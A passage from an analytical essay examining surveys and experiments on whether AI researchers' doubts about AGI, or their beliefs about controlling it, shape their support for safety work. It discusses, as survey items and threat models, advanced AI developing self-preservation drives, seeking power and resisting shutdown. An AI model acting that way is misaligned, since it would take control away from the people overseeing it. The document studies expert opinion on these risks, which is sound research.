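Doubters did name hype five times as often as believers did, but it is hard to say whether hype counts as a safety concern. Someone who names it might worry that exaggerated claims lead hospitals to trust systems that don't work, which is close to Marcus's argument, or that hype will end in disappointment and a loss of research funding. O'Donovan and colleagues' example is a researcher who complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". That researcher may think people already worry too much about AI's dangers.

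The survey therefore supports a narrower claim than the redirection view. Doubters are less likely to put existential risk or alignment first and more likely to put hype first, but the survey gives no sign that they worry more about present harms in general.

#### Why one top worry can't measure total concern

A question about someone's greatest worry shows which worry comes first, but not how strong it is. Imagine two engineers who rate their worries from 0 to 10:

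| | Misinformation | Extinction | Hype | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 9 | 8 | 2 | Misinformation |
| Second engineer | 1 | 0 | 3 | Hype |

The first engineer is far more worried about extinction than the second is about anything. Yet the survey would record one main worry for each, and neither would be among the 3.4% who named existential risk.

The UCL team also let the same researchers select any number of possible harms from a list. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 77% selected misinformation and fake news, although only 9% named misinformation as their greatest worry. The use of personal data without consent was selected by 65%, while 4% named privacy as their greatest worry. Many more researchers may therefore take existential risk seriously than the 3.4% who named it as their greatest worry.

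O'Donovan and colleagues describe the small share of researchers who put extinction first as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term risks, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. But researchers who put other risks first don't necessarily dismiss extinction.

The same problem affects the comparison between believers and doubters. People who don't expect AGI have little reason to name a risk that depends on it, so they will name something else even if they aren't very worried about it. Their answers would shift towards other risks whether doubt had redirected their concern or reduced it. To tell the difference, researchers would need to ask believers and doubters to rate each risk separately, and then ask what they would give up to reduce it.

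#### Who wants AI to develop as fast as possible

The survey also asked whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". This is a better measure of caution, because respondents did not have to choose between risks. Tech Brew reports that 29% of all respondents agreed and about 40% disagreed. Believers were significantly more likely than other researchers to agree. Since believers made up 51% of the sample, the share of them who agreed must have been between 29% and about 57%.

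This result counts against the view that doubters are the main obstacle to safety work. The people surest that AGI would come were also keener to hurry, perhaps because they were more likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Doubters were less enthusiastic about speed, which fits the redirection view, but their reason may not be concern about safety. An engineer who thinks the industry is pursuing something impossible could oppose the rush simply because it wastes money.

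## The view that beliefs about control matter more

On this view, engineers disagree about safety work mainly because some picture advanced AI as a tool that people can control, while others picture an agent with drives of its own. Their beliefs about whether anyone can build AGI matter less. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AGI believers were keener than other researchers to develop AI quickly, which suggests that people can expect AGI without fearing it. Someone who thinks AGI will come, and that people will direct it like any other software, has little reason to slow down.

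In the earlier calculation, control research was worth 18 times as much to the believer as to the doubter. Two engineers might both put the chance of AGI at 0.9, as the believer did, but disagree about how dangerous it would be. One thinks AGI would cause a catastrophe one time in ten. The other expects people to switch off any system that misbehaves, and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000. The research is then worth 1,000 times as much to the first engineer as to the second, who values it far less than the doubter did. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that two people who agree on the chance of AGI can disagree more about the value of safety work than a believer and a doubter do.

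The 2022 interviews offer some support for this view, since each argument about control failed to convince about a third of the people who expected AGI. But the arguments also failed to convince most of the doubters, so opinions about control were related to opinions about feasibility.

### How Field surveyed 111 experts

Field ran a survey to find out which beliefs lie behind the disagreement. It was a project for the ERA:AI Fellowship, a summer programme in Cambridge that also funded it. Field emailed 1,090 people who had at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or had published a peer-reviewed paper. Most had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the fellowship. About 10% replied.

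Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship, and people who join such a programme are likely to be more worried about AI than their colleagues. Interest in the subject may also have affected which of the other 1,000 or so people answered.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To write them, Field used the language model Claude to identify participants' main objections and counterarguments in 42 of the 2022 interviews, then turned the nine most common into claims. The statements therefore reflect what researchers say when someone presents the case for worrying about control. None of the statements is about whether AGI will ever exist. The closest two are about how far away AGI is and whether existing methods can produce it.

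| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
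| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

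Fewer than 111 people seem to have rated the statements. The percentages and averages all fit a group of 83, made up of 55 academics, 14 people in industry, 7 safety researchers and 7 others. For instance, every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh. If one safety researcher had moved from "agree" to "strongly agree", that group's average would have risen by 0.14.

### The tool outlook and the agent outlook

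To find answers that tended to go together, Field drew a diagram linking pairs with a correlation of at least 0.25, and two clusters appeared. (A correlation of 0 means that two answers have no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means that one predicts the other exactly.)

People in the cluster that Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" agree that future AIs will be tools, that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They tend to compare AI with other software and to know less about the AI safety literature. One respondent wrote that current language models have no motivations of their own and that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal", meaning a system can have a lot of one without the other.

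People in the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster expect AI to develop drives for self-preservation and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. They see future AI as more like a new species than a tool, and are more likely to work in safety research.

Respondents' outlooks were also associated with when they wanted AGI built. Of the 83 respondents, 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. This is good evidence for the view that beliefs about control matter more, because both groups thought AGI worth hurrying or forbidding. However, only six people never wanted AGI, and eagerness for AGI could make engineers more likely to believe that an off switch will work, rather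 than the reverse.

Using the two outlooks to explain attitudes to safety work is partly circular. Field defines them by five statements, and two of those, that risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned, are themselves attitudes to risk. Only the other three, about tools, off switches and emerging drives, describe what someone thinks AI will be like.

The beliefs within each outlook are also less closely linked than the word "cluster" suggests. With a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many people must combine beliefs from both sides. At least 17 of the 83, for example, agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. They may think that the public debate exaggerates a real problem.

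### Dismissing AGI while worrying about catastrophe

The survey's most useful result for judging the effect of doubt comes from two percentages. Field found that 42% thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about, yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These add up to more than 100%, so some people must have agreed with both. In a group of 83, the percentages correspond to 35 and 64 people:

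$$\text{number who agreed with both} \ge 35 + 64 - 83 = 16$$

At least 16 people agreed with both statements, which is 19% of the whole group and 46% of the 35 who dismissed AGI as too distant. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect about 27 people to have agreed with both, and the maximum is 35.

These people's answers were consistent, because the statement about researchers' concern mentions catastrophic risks but not AGI, and a criminal might cause a catastrophe with a much less capable system. Another respondent thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, and pointed instead to slow harms such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Respondents could also easily agree that researchers "should be concerned", since agreeing commits nobody to any particular work.

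The same arithmetic gives a minimum for other combinations:

| Opinion about AGI | Attitude to safety | Smallest possible number with both |
|---|---|---|
| Too far away to be worth worrying about (35 people) | Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 16 (46% of the 35) |
| Too far away to be worth worrying about (35 people) | Did not agree that safety work wastes time | 21 (60% of the 35) |
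| Did not agree that existing methods can produce AGI (61 people) | Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 42 (69% of the 61) |

Some of the 61 people in the bottom row were neutral about existing methods rather than doubtful. Even so, these figures make it hard to argue that people who set AGI aside generally think safety work is pointless.

These results do not show that beliefs about control matter more, though, because at least 12 of the 31 people who thought future AIs would be mere tools still said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A tool such as a crane can be dangerous without having any drives. An engineer who sees AI as a tool may want more testing and better safeguards against misuse, but see little point in studying how a machine might resist shutdown. This view would then have more influence on which safety work the engineer supports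 than on whether they support any.

Field also reports that the statement about AGI being too far away was "highly correlated with other beliefs", so respondents' opinions about how far away AGI is and whether it can be controlled were connected. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away may never have considered whether people could switch it off. To find out which belief matters more, researchers would need to compare people who agree about one and disagree about the other, and 83 respondents are too few for many such comparisons.

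#### Where safety researchers and academics differ

The group averages allow a rough comparison. If experts disagree more about control than about feasibility, safety researchers and academics should differ most on the statements about control.

They differ by 1.64 points on whether we can always turn off an AI, but by only 0.52 on whether future AIs will be tools and 0.36 on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge. The gaps on feasibility lie in between, at 1.32 points for whether AGI is too far away and 1.17 for whether existing methods can produce it.

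With seven safety researchers, a gap of half a point could easily be due to chance, but gaps above one point probably are not. The result supports only part of the view. Academics' average agreement that advanced AI would develop drives of its own was above the midpoint, but they were much less sure than safety researchers that such a system would be impossible to stop. They were also more likely to think that AGI is distant, and that difference is nearly as large, so beliefs about feasibility do not clearly matter less than beliefs about control.

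#### What the people in industry said

The 14 respondents in industry are the survey's closest match to engineers who build commercial systems. They were more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated (3.57 against 3.27) and to see future AIs as tools (3.50 against 3.09). But they disagreed more strongly than any other group in the table that safety work wastes time, averaging 1.86 where even the safety researchers averaged 2.14.

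These answers fit the idea that people with the tool outlook still value safety work. An engineer who ships software has usually seen what happens when nobody tests it, and may take "safety work" to mean testing. Field did not define the phrase, so safety researchers may have taken it to mean something quite different. But in a group of 14, chance could easily produce any of these differences from academics. The industry respondents are also a little less confident than academics that we can always turn off an AI, whereas we would expect people with the tool outlook to be more confident.

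### Whether sceptics have simply not read the arguments

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Respondents said how well they knew four AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", also called instrumental incentives. 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, but these figures show that at least 37% had.

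People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). With a sample of about 83, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.43.

Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% (probably three people) agreed that we can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the others.

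People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Field also asked about "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on a set of examples. Most people who train models do something like this, yet 43% of the experts had at most heard of the phrase. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew "instrumental convergence" well.

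The correlation may also arise because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in October 2023. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%. The researchers could not tell whether the thinking or the concern came first. They note that thinking about a topic should improve predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are concerned.

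The other possible explanation is how Field recruited people. The seven safety researchers learned the vocabulary through their work, and they rated the statement that risks are overstated 1.57 on average, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. A few people who are extreme on both measures can create a weak correlation in a sample this size, even if familiarity makes no difference among the other 76. Field does not report the correlation without the seven researchers.

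The 2022 interviews also count against the idea that unfamiliarity explains most of the scepticism. About two in five participants with a clear view did not accept the argument about instrumental incentives even after Gates explained it.

### What AI authors told AI Impacts about control

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had far more respondents than Field's and did not recruit from a safety programme. Answers to its questions about control show that many researchers take the problem seriously, but most don't think it is the best thing to work on now.

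Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in three ways, each put to a different random group:

| What might cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power | People | Gave it at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 51% |
| Future advances in AI, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one of several ways that advances in AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. But the group that read about loss of control gave slightly higher answers. The difference may be chance, or the mention of control may have made a vague danger easier to imagine. Either way, the answers are too rough to treat as careful estimates, and a researcher who typed 10% may never act on that number.

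Respondents were less worried about control when they could compare it with other dangers. The survey described eleven scenarios and asked 1,345 people how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by level of concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing people's role in decisions came tenth. More than 30% still thought each of these two scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern.

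About 650 people judged how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. The median answer was at least an even chance for every trait except "take actions to attain power", the one the agent outlook depends on most. Respondents were therefore more willing to believe in very capable AI than in AI that seeks power, which is what we would expect if beliefs about control matter more.

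All of these people answered before AI agents could do much work on their own. Engineers now have much more experience with systems that act without step-by-step instructions, which may have changed their opinions about control in either direction.

#### Important, difficult and not urgent

Most respondents thought Stuart Russell's alignment problem was important (54% called it at least very important) and harder than other problems in AI (36% chose "harder" and 21% "much harder"). But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

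Beliefs about control alone don't easily explain those answers. If such beliefs determined people's attitudes to safety work, those who thought the problem very important should also have wanted researchers to start on it. Some may have thought, like Michael Littman, that such work is premature. Others may have expected AGI to be so far off that the work could wait, in which case their opinion about feasibility still mattered. Respondents also had to compare alignment with every other problem in AI, including the one they had chosen to work on.

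#### Why doubters can support "AI safety research"

Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, and AI Impacts reports that a third of participants wanted "much more".

An engineer who doubts that AGI is possible could easily support more safety research, because the survey defined such research broadly. Of its four standard examples, only research on long-term existential risks depends closely on expecting something like AGI. Others, such as making algorithms easier to interpret and proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, apply to existing software too. An engineer who thinks AGI is impossible might answer "more" because they want a hospital to know why its software recommended a treatment.

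Half of the respondents saw an extra example about bias, but it made no measurable difference. If many doubters had been withholding support because "AI safety" sounded like a worry about superintelligence, the example should have persuaded some of them. Respondents may have already understood the definition broadly, or one more example may have been too little to change anyone's mind. The survey left out researchers who publish at the main AI ethics conferences, and they might have cared more about the addition.

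We can't infer from the 70% figure how many doubters want more safety research, because AI Impacts did not report doubters' answers separately. If doubters made up about a quarter of its sample, as they did in the UCL survey, all of them could be among the 30% who did not ask for more. Field's survey is much smaller but gives firmer evidence on this point. At least 21 of the 35 people who thought AGI was too far away to worry about did not agree that safety work wastes time.

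## Whether beliefs about AGI cause attitudes to safety work

In the 2022 interviews and the UCL survey, people who doubted AGI were less likely than believers to accept arguments about control or to name existential risk as their greatest worry. The belief may affect the attitude, the attitude may affect the belief, or something else may affect both, so a doubter who came to expect AGI might not support more safety work.

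These studies can't separate the three explanations, because they asked each person about both subjects at about the same time. A shared cause could produce a gap if, for example, half of a group of 200 engineers worked beside safety researchers, and talking with them made those engineers more likely both to expect AGI and to support research on controlling it.

| | Believers | Believers who support control research | Doubters | Doubters who support control research |
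|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work beside safety researchers | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Work elsewhere | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| All 200 engineers | 140 | 92 (66%) | 60 | 28 (47%) |

Within each workplace, believers and doubters support the research equally, so changing an engineer's mind about AGI would not change their support. Yet a survey that didn't record where people work would show a gap of 19 percentage points between the two groups.

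University rank and subfield may have influenced both beliefs about AGI and attitudes to safety work among the researchers interviewed in 2022. Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to expect AGI (a correlation of 0.27) and to accept both arguments about control (0.37). People who worked on computer vision were less likely than others to expect AGI, and 57% of them did not accept the alignment argument.

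University rank probably explains only part of the link. Its correlation with accepting the alignment argument alone was 0.28. If rank were the only thing connecting that argument with belief in AGI, the two would have a correlation of about 0.27 × 0.28, or 0.08. The actual correlation, calculated from the interview answers, is about 0.28. The comparison is rough because the rankings cover only the academics and Gates checked many correlations, some of which may be due to chance.

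An experiment can rule out shared causes. If researchers choose at random who reads a text, the groups should otherwise be alike on average.

### What happened when Americans read AI forecasts

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the closest experiment, reported in *The Journal of Politics* (abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The control group saw no forecast.

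Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, and rated how much they worried about this. They also rated several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining. Menon and Zhang wanted to know whether people are more willing to act when a danger seems closer.

Menon and Zhang found that forecasts with shorter timelines did not increase worry about job loss or support for the policies. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences did not differ.

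Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim that disruption was imminent. That is plausible, since a reader in March 2024 might well have dismissed as hype a forecast that AI would take over most work by 2026. But they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. The result also doesn't show that the 2060 group worried more than the other two, because an effect that just reaches significance can be only slightly larger than one that doesn't.

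The forecasts had no effect on policy preferences, but the experiment can't show how a large change in belief would affect those preferences, because the forecasts hardly changed what people believed. Participants who read them predicted automation only slightly sooner, if at all, and Menon and Zhang conclude that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn".

If a forecast persuaded 5% of its readers and all of them then began to support a policy, support would rise by five points. With about 610 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly six points between one of the groups and the control group, so the experiment could have missed the effect even if belief completely determined support.

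The experiment also provides little evidence on whether doubt about AGI changes engineers' support for safety work. Its participants were members of the public. In all three forecasts, transformative AI arrived, so nobody read an argument that it never would. The policies were mostly about jobs, and a person who wants the government to pay for retraining may have no opinion on whether companies should test their models before release.

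A direct test would give engineers arguments for or against the possibility of AGI, check that their beliefs had changed, and then ask about particular kinds of safety work. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered study in which 1,500 people would watch a short video about economics. Some would learn how technology can replace workers, some how it can make workers more productive, and the rest about an unrelated economic theorem. The outcomes include an index of support for AI regulation, so the results could show whether ideas about jobs affect that support. But none of the videos is about whether AGI will exist, and the registry entry from June 2026 contains no results.

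Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but they too asked about AI's economic effects. Their method would suit a study of engineers because, besides asking people what they supported, they recorded whether those people signed petitions on Change.org. Signing a petition takes little effort, but it is a better sign of commitment than a rating on a scale.

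Menon and Zhang may also have varied a belief that matters less than others. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how fast AI will progress. If the same is true of attitudes to safety work, telling engineers that AGI is close would do little to change those attitudes unless it also changed their minds about what AGI would do.

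### Attempts to persuade researchers

Field tried to change the minds of AI experts. Participants rated the nine statements about AGI and safety, read one of four texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again.

| Text | What it offered the reader |
|---|---|
| "Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell | A summary of the alignment problem by a leading AI researcher |
| "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy | A warning about technology that concentrates on fields other than AI |
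| "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner | A vivid scenario set in the near future |
| A *WIRED* article by Will Knight | News of a way to block malicious uses of AI, with no mention of AGI or existential risk |

Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. After reading, they were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned about them, but neither change was statistically significant. Field thinks the similar response to such different texts suggests that experts hold firm and coherent worldviews.

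The experiment was too small to establish whether beliefs about AGI affect attitudes to safety work. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. On the statement that risks are overstated, two groups of that size could differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale by chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading can detect smaller effects, but someone who has just rated a statement may repeat the rating to seem consistent.

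Even a large shift would not have shown whether beliefs about AGI cause attitudes to safety work. In their texts, Russell and Aschenbrenner make a case about the dangers of AI as well as its future abilities, so Field could not have told which part had persuaded people. Some readers resisted the forecasts. One objected to extending a trend line, and remarked that the same reasoning about computer chips would eventually give transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom.

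Gates had much more time to persuade each person. In July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 participants, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

These figures suggest that a conversation can influence researchers, but they come from yes-or-no answers that researchers gave to their own interviewer, and some may have said yes out of politeness. The interviewer did not ask which beliefs had changed, or in which direction, so a researcher who came away surer that AGI is a fantasy could truthfully have reported a lasting effect. In fact, people who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report one (45%) than people who had not. The study also had no comparison group of researchers who had not been interviewed, and nobody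 checked what the 12 had done at work.

The follow-up offers a small test of whether doubt about AGI makes people less open to safety arguments. If it does, doubters should have reported fewer lasting effects and fewer new actions. Gates found that people's timelines did not predict either, and some participants who had said AGI would never happen reported doing something new at work. Doubters were less likely to say during the interview that they had changed their minds, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and could be due to chance.

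Participants' actions also differed from their stated interests. Thirteen had told Gates they were potentially interested in alignment research, but none of them was among the 12 who reported a new action. Gates found this strange, and it is a reason not to treat stated interest in safety work as a measure of what an engineer will do.

### Timelines and support from 2016 to 2023

The AI Impacts surveys offer another kind of evidence, because they asked similar questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If shorter timelines cause more support for safety research, support should have risen most when the forecasts moved most. The figures that Grace and colleagues report show the opposite:

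| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Wanted society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| People who answered the question about priority | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year, while support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved by 13 years and support rose by two points. Sampling error can't explain the difference between the two rises in support. The true rise in the earlier period was probably between 9 and 28 points, and the true change in the later period was probably between a fall of 4 points and a rise of 8.

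Other forecasts make a timeline effect look even less likely for the earlier period. The forecast date for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022. Researchers in the later surveys also gave later dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, yet they wanted more safety research.

Much of the rise may have happened before GPT-3, and well before ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 68% already wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. According to Field, the median forecast in that survey was 2060, almost the same as in 2016. However, the 2019 questionnaire described safety more broadly than AI Impacts did, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so the wording may account for part of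 the increase.

Expectations of disaster didn't rise as timelines shortened, either. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction. In 2023, respondents expected HLMI 13 years sooner, but only 38% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

This evidence counts against a simple rule that people support safety work more when they expect AGI sooner. But it doesn't prove that timelines have no effect, because other things changed between the surveys. Expectations of disaster fell, which might have reduced support by about as much as shorter timelines increased it.

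Another problem is that AI Impacts asked how much priority safety research should have "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". By October 2023, thousands of people had signed open letters about AI's dangers, and governments had begun to write rules. A researcher who thought society was now doing more could want more effort than they did in 2022 and still give the same answer.

AI Impacts also questioned a new sample each time, so nobody knows whether the people who shortened their timelines were the same people who came to want more safety research. Shorter timelines also don't show that doubt fell, since the combined forecast could have moved 13 years earlier because believers expected HLMI sooner, while the people who thought it impossible didn't change their minds. Researchers who doubted AGI in 2023 and changed their minds after the advances of 2025 and 2026 would provide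 much better evidence, but only if someone had recorded their attitudes to safety work before and after.

### How attitudes could come first

An engineer who dislikes safety work has a motive to doubt that AGI is possible. If more testing would delay a product, the engineer can more easily oppose the delay with a clear conscience if they believe the danger cannot exist. Engineers who think of themselves as building useful things may also doubt AGI because they do not want to believe that their field could end in catastrophe.

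Safety researchers have the opposite motive, since their work matters more if AGI is coming. The three alignment researchers Gates interviewed expected AGI soon. That belief may have drawn them to the field, or years among like-minded colleagues may have led them to expect AGI sooner, and three people are too few to show which.

The history of AI gives researchers another reason to avoid talk of AGI. The chapter on ethics and safety in the AAAI report describes several "winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed after researchers promised too much. In 1973, for example, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British Science Research Council to sharply cut its support for AI. Other computer scientists often viewed the field with suspicion. Before deep learning succeeded, even many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and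 stressed the statistical rigour of their work.

According to the AAAI chapter, researchers learned from this to be careful and avoid speculating about the future, while philosophers such as Nick Bostrom speculated instead. The argument that machines might escape human control then conflicted with this caution. Researchers who worried about immediate harms, such as discrimination, got somewhat more support from academics, and they set up conferences on AI ethics and fairness.

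This account suggests a shared cause more than an effect of attitudes on beliefs. A researcher who has learned to distrust speculation would hesitate both to say that AGI is coming and to endorse research on controlling it, even if neither opinion influenced the other. This distrust could affect what people say more than what they think. Someone who privately gives AGI an even chance might still disagree that it is "inevitable", because a confident claim about the distant future seems unprofessional.

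The habit of avoiding talk about AGI has weakened. The AAAI chapter notes that a good number of leading academics have broken with it and signed statements such as the 2023 pause letter. As more researchers feel free to talk about AGI, the share who say they expect it could rise along with the share who say they worry about controlling it, even if neither opinion causes the other.

In 2018, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, described a more deliberate form of reverse causation. He distinguished *intellectual* scepticism, which aims to understand superintelligence better, from *politicised* scepticism, which people express in public to achieve something else. The model for politicised scepticism is the campaign that tobacco companies began in the 1950s. To avoid regulation, they promoted the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking causes cancer.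 Fossil fuel companies later did much the same with climate change.

Baum thought AI companies might one day cast doubt on superintelligence to protect their profits from regulation. Academics might do so to protect their field's reputation and funding. In either case, the public doubt would result from opposition to regulation or fear of another AI winter.

Baum acknowledged that the evidence for this was thin in 2018. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and much of the debate was constructive and took place in scholarly journals. Baum cited a survey of 45 projects that aimed to build AGI, only two of which dismissed concerns about its risks. He found hints of politicised scepticism in remarks by executives and academics but could not establish their motives. A person who has a political reason to express a doubt can also sincerely hold it.

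Baum's argument applies better to public statements than to surveys, since an engineer gains nothing politically from ticking "disagree" on a confidential form. Executives' public statements could still influence what their engineers believe. But a company that tells investors it is building AGI can't easily tell regulators that AGI is impossible, so it has more to gain from questioning whether AGI is dangerous than whether it is possible.

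## How doubters and believers differ on regulation and company practice

People who doubt that AGI is coming have argued both for and against regulating AI, and so have people who expect it. It is therefore hard to predict which laws someone wants from their view of AGI. It is easier to predict their attitude to a few measures, such as limits on using AI to build more capable AI, which matter mainly to people who think AI could do that work.

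### What a community of method doubters wants

The AAAI survey of 475 people, published in March 2025, is the best evidence on the policies favoured by people who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, because 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, and 82% thought that any AGI developed by private companies should be publicly controlled. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 46% doubted scaling and opposed a pause, and at least 58% doubted scaling and wanted public control.

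Many respondents seem to have had another route to AGI in mind, which may explain why people who didn't expect to see it still wanted it under public control. AAAI found that 62% of those who answered questions about reasoning thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic. The panel members who wrote about robots saw no intrinsic obstacle so far to machines that match or surpass people. Someone who thinks AGI will never exist can also say who should control it without giving anything up.

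Some respondents may have opposed a pause because they thought AGI too distant to justify one, and others because they thought researchers need to keep working to find out how to make AI safe. Self-interest may also have influenced their answers. Two thirds of the respondents worked in universities, and a pause might have stopped their own research, whereas public control of AGI would mainly restrict companies.

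People who doubt that scaling will lead to AGI can also strongly support safety work. TechSpot quotes Stuart Russell, a member of the AAAI panel, criticising the vast investment in scaling because developers have made no comparable effort to understand their systems. He is questioning both scaling's prospects and its safety, since engineers who don't understand a system will struggle to predict when it will fail.

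#### How many people the safety figures describe

The figures of 72% for technical research and 61% for regulation come from only some of the 475 respondents, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose AI with a physical body. AAAI's percentages for ethics and safety are all consistent with a group of about 160, or a third of the sample. If that estimate is right, about 115 people named technical research as a key strategy and about 97 named regulation.

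The 160 people who answered probably cared more about safety than those who didn't, since 67.5% of them called the topic relevant or very relevant to their own research. If everyone had answered, support for regulation might have been well below 61%.

Even within this group, regulation was less popular than education (74%) or interdisciplinary work (85.5%). Some respondents wrote that they wanted legal accountability and enforced safety standards. Others said regulation was ineffective because people do not uphold existing standards. Respondents could hold this second opinion regardless of when, or whether, they expected AGI.

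### Doubt as a reason to regulate less

In August 2025, two White House advisers used doubts about AGI to reject the fears of people who want stronger controls on AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying that the term was not useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025).

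Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that the debate on regulation would have been vastly different if companies had not kept releasing more impressive models. If so, a disappointing model could make legislators less willing to prepare for AGI, even though one release is weak evidence about the long term.

#### David Sacks and the missing take-off

David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument. He wrote that pessimists had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialised.

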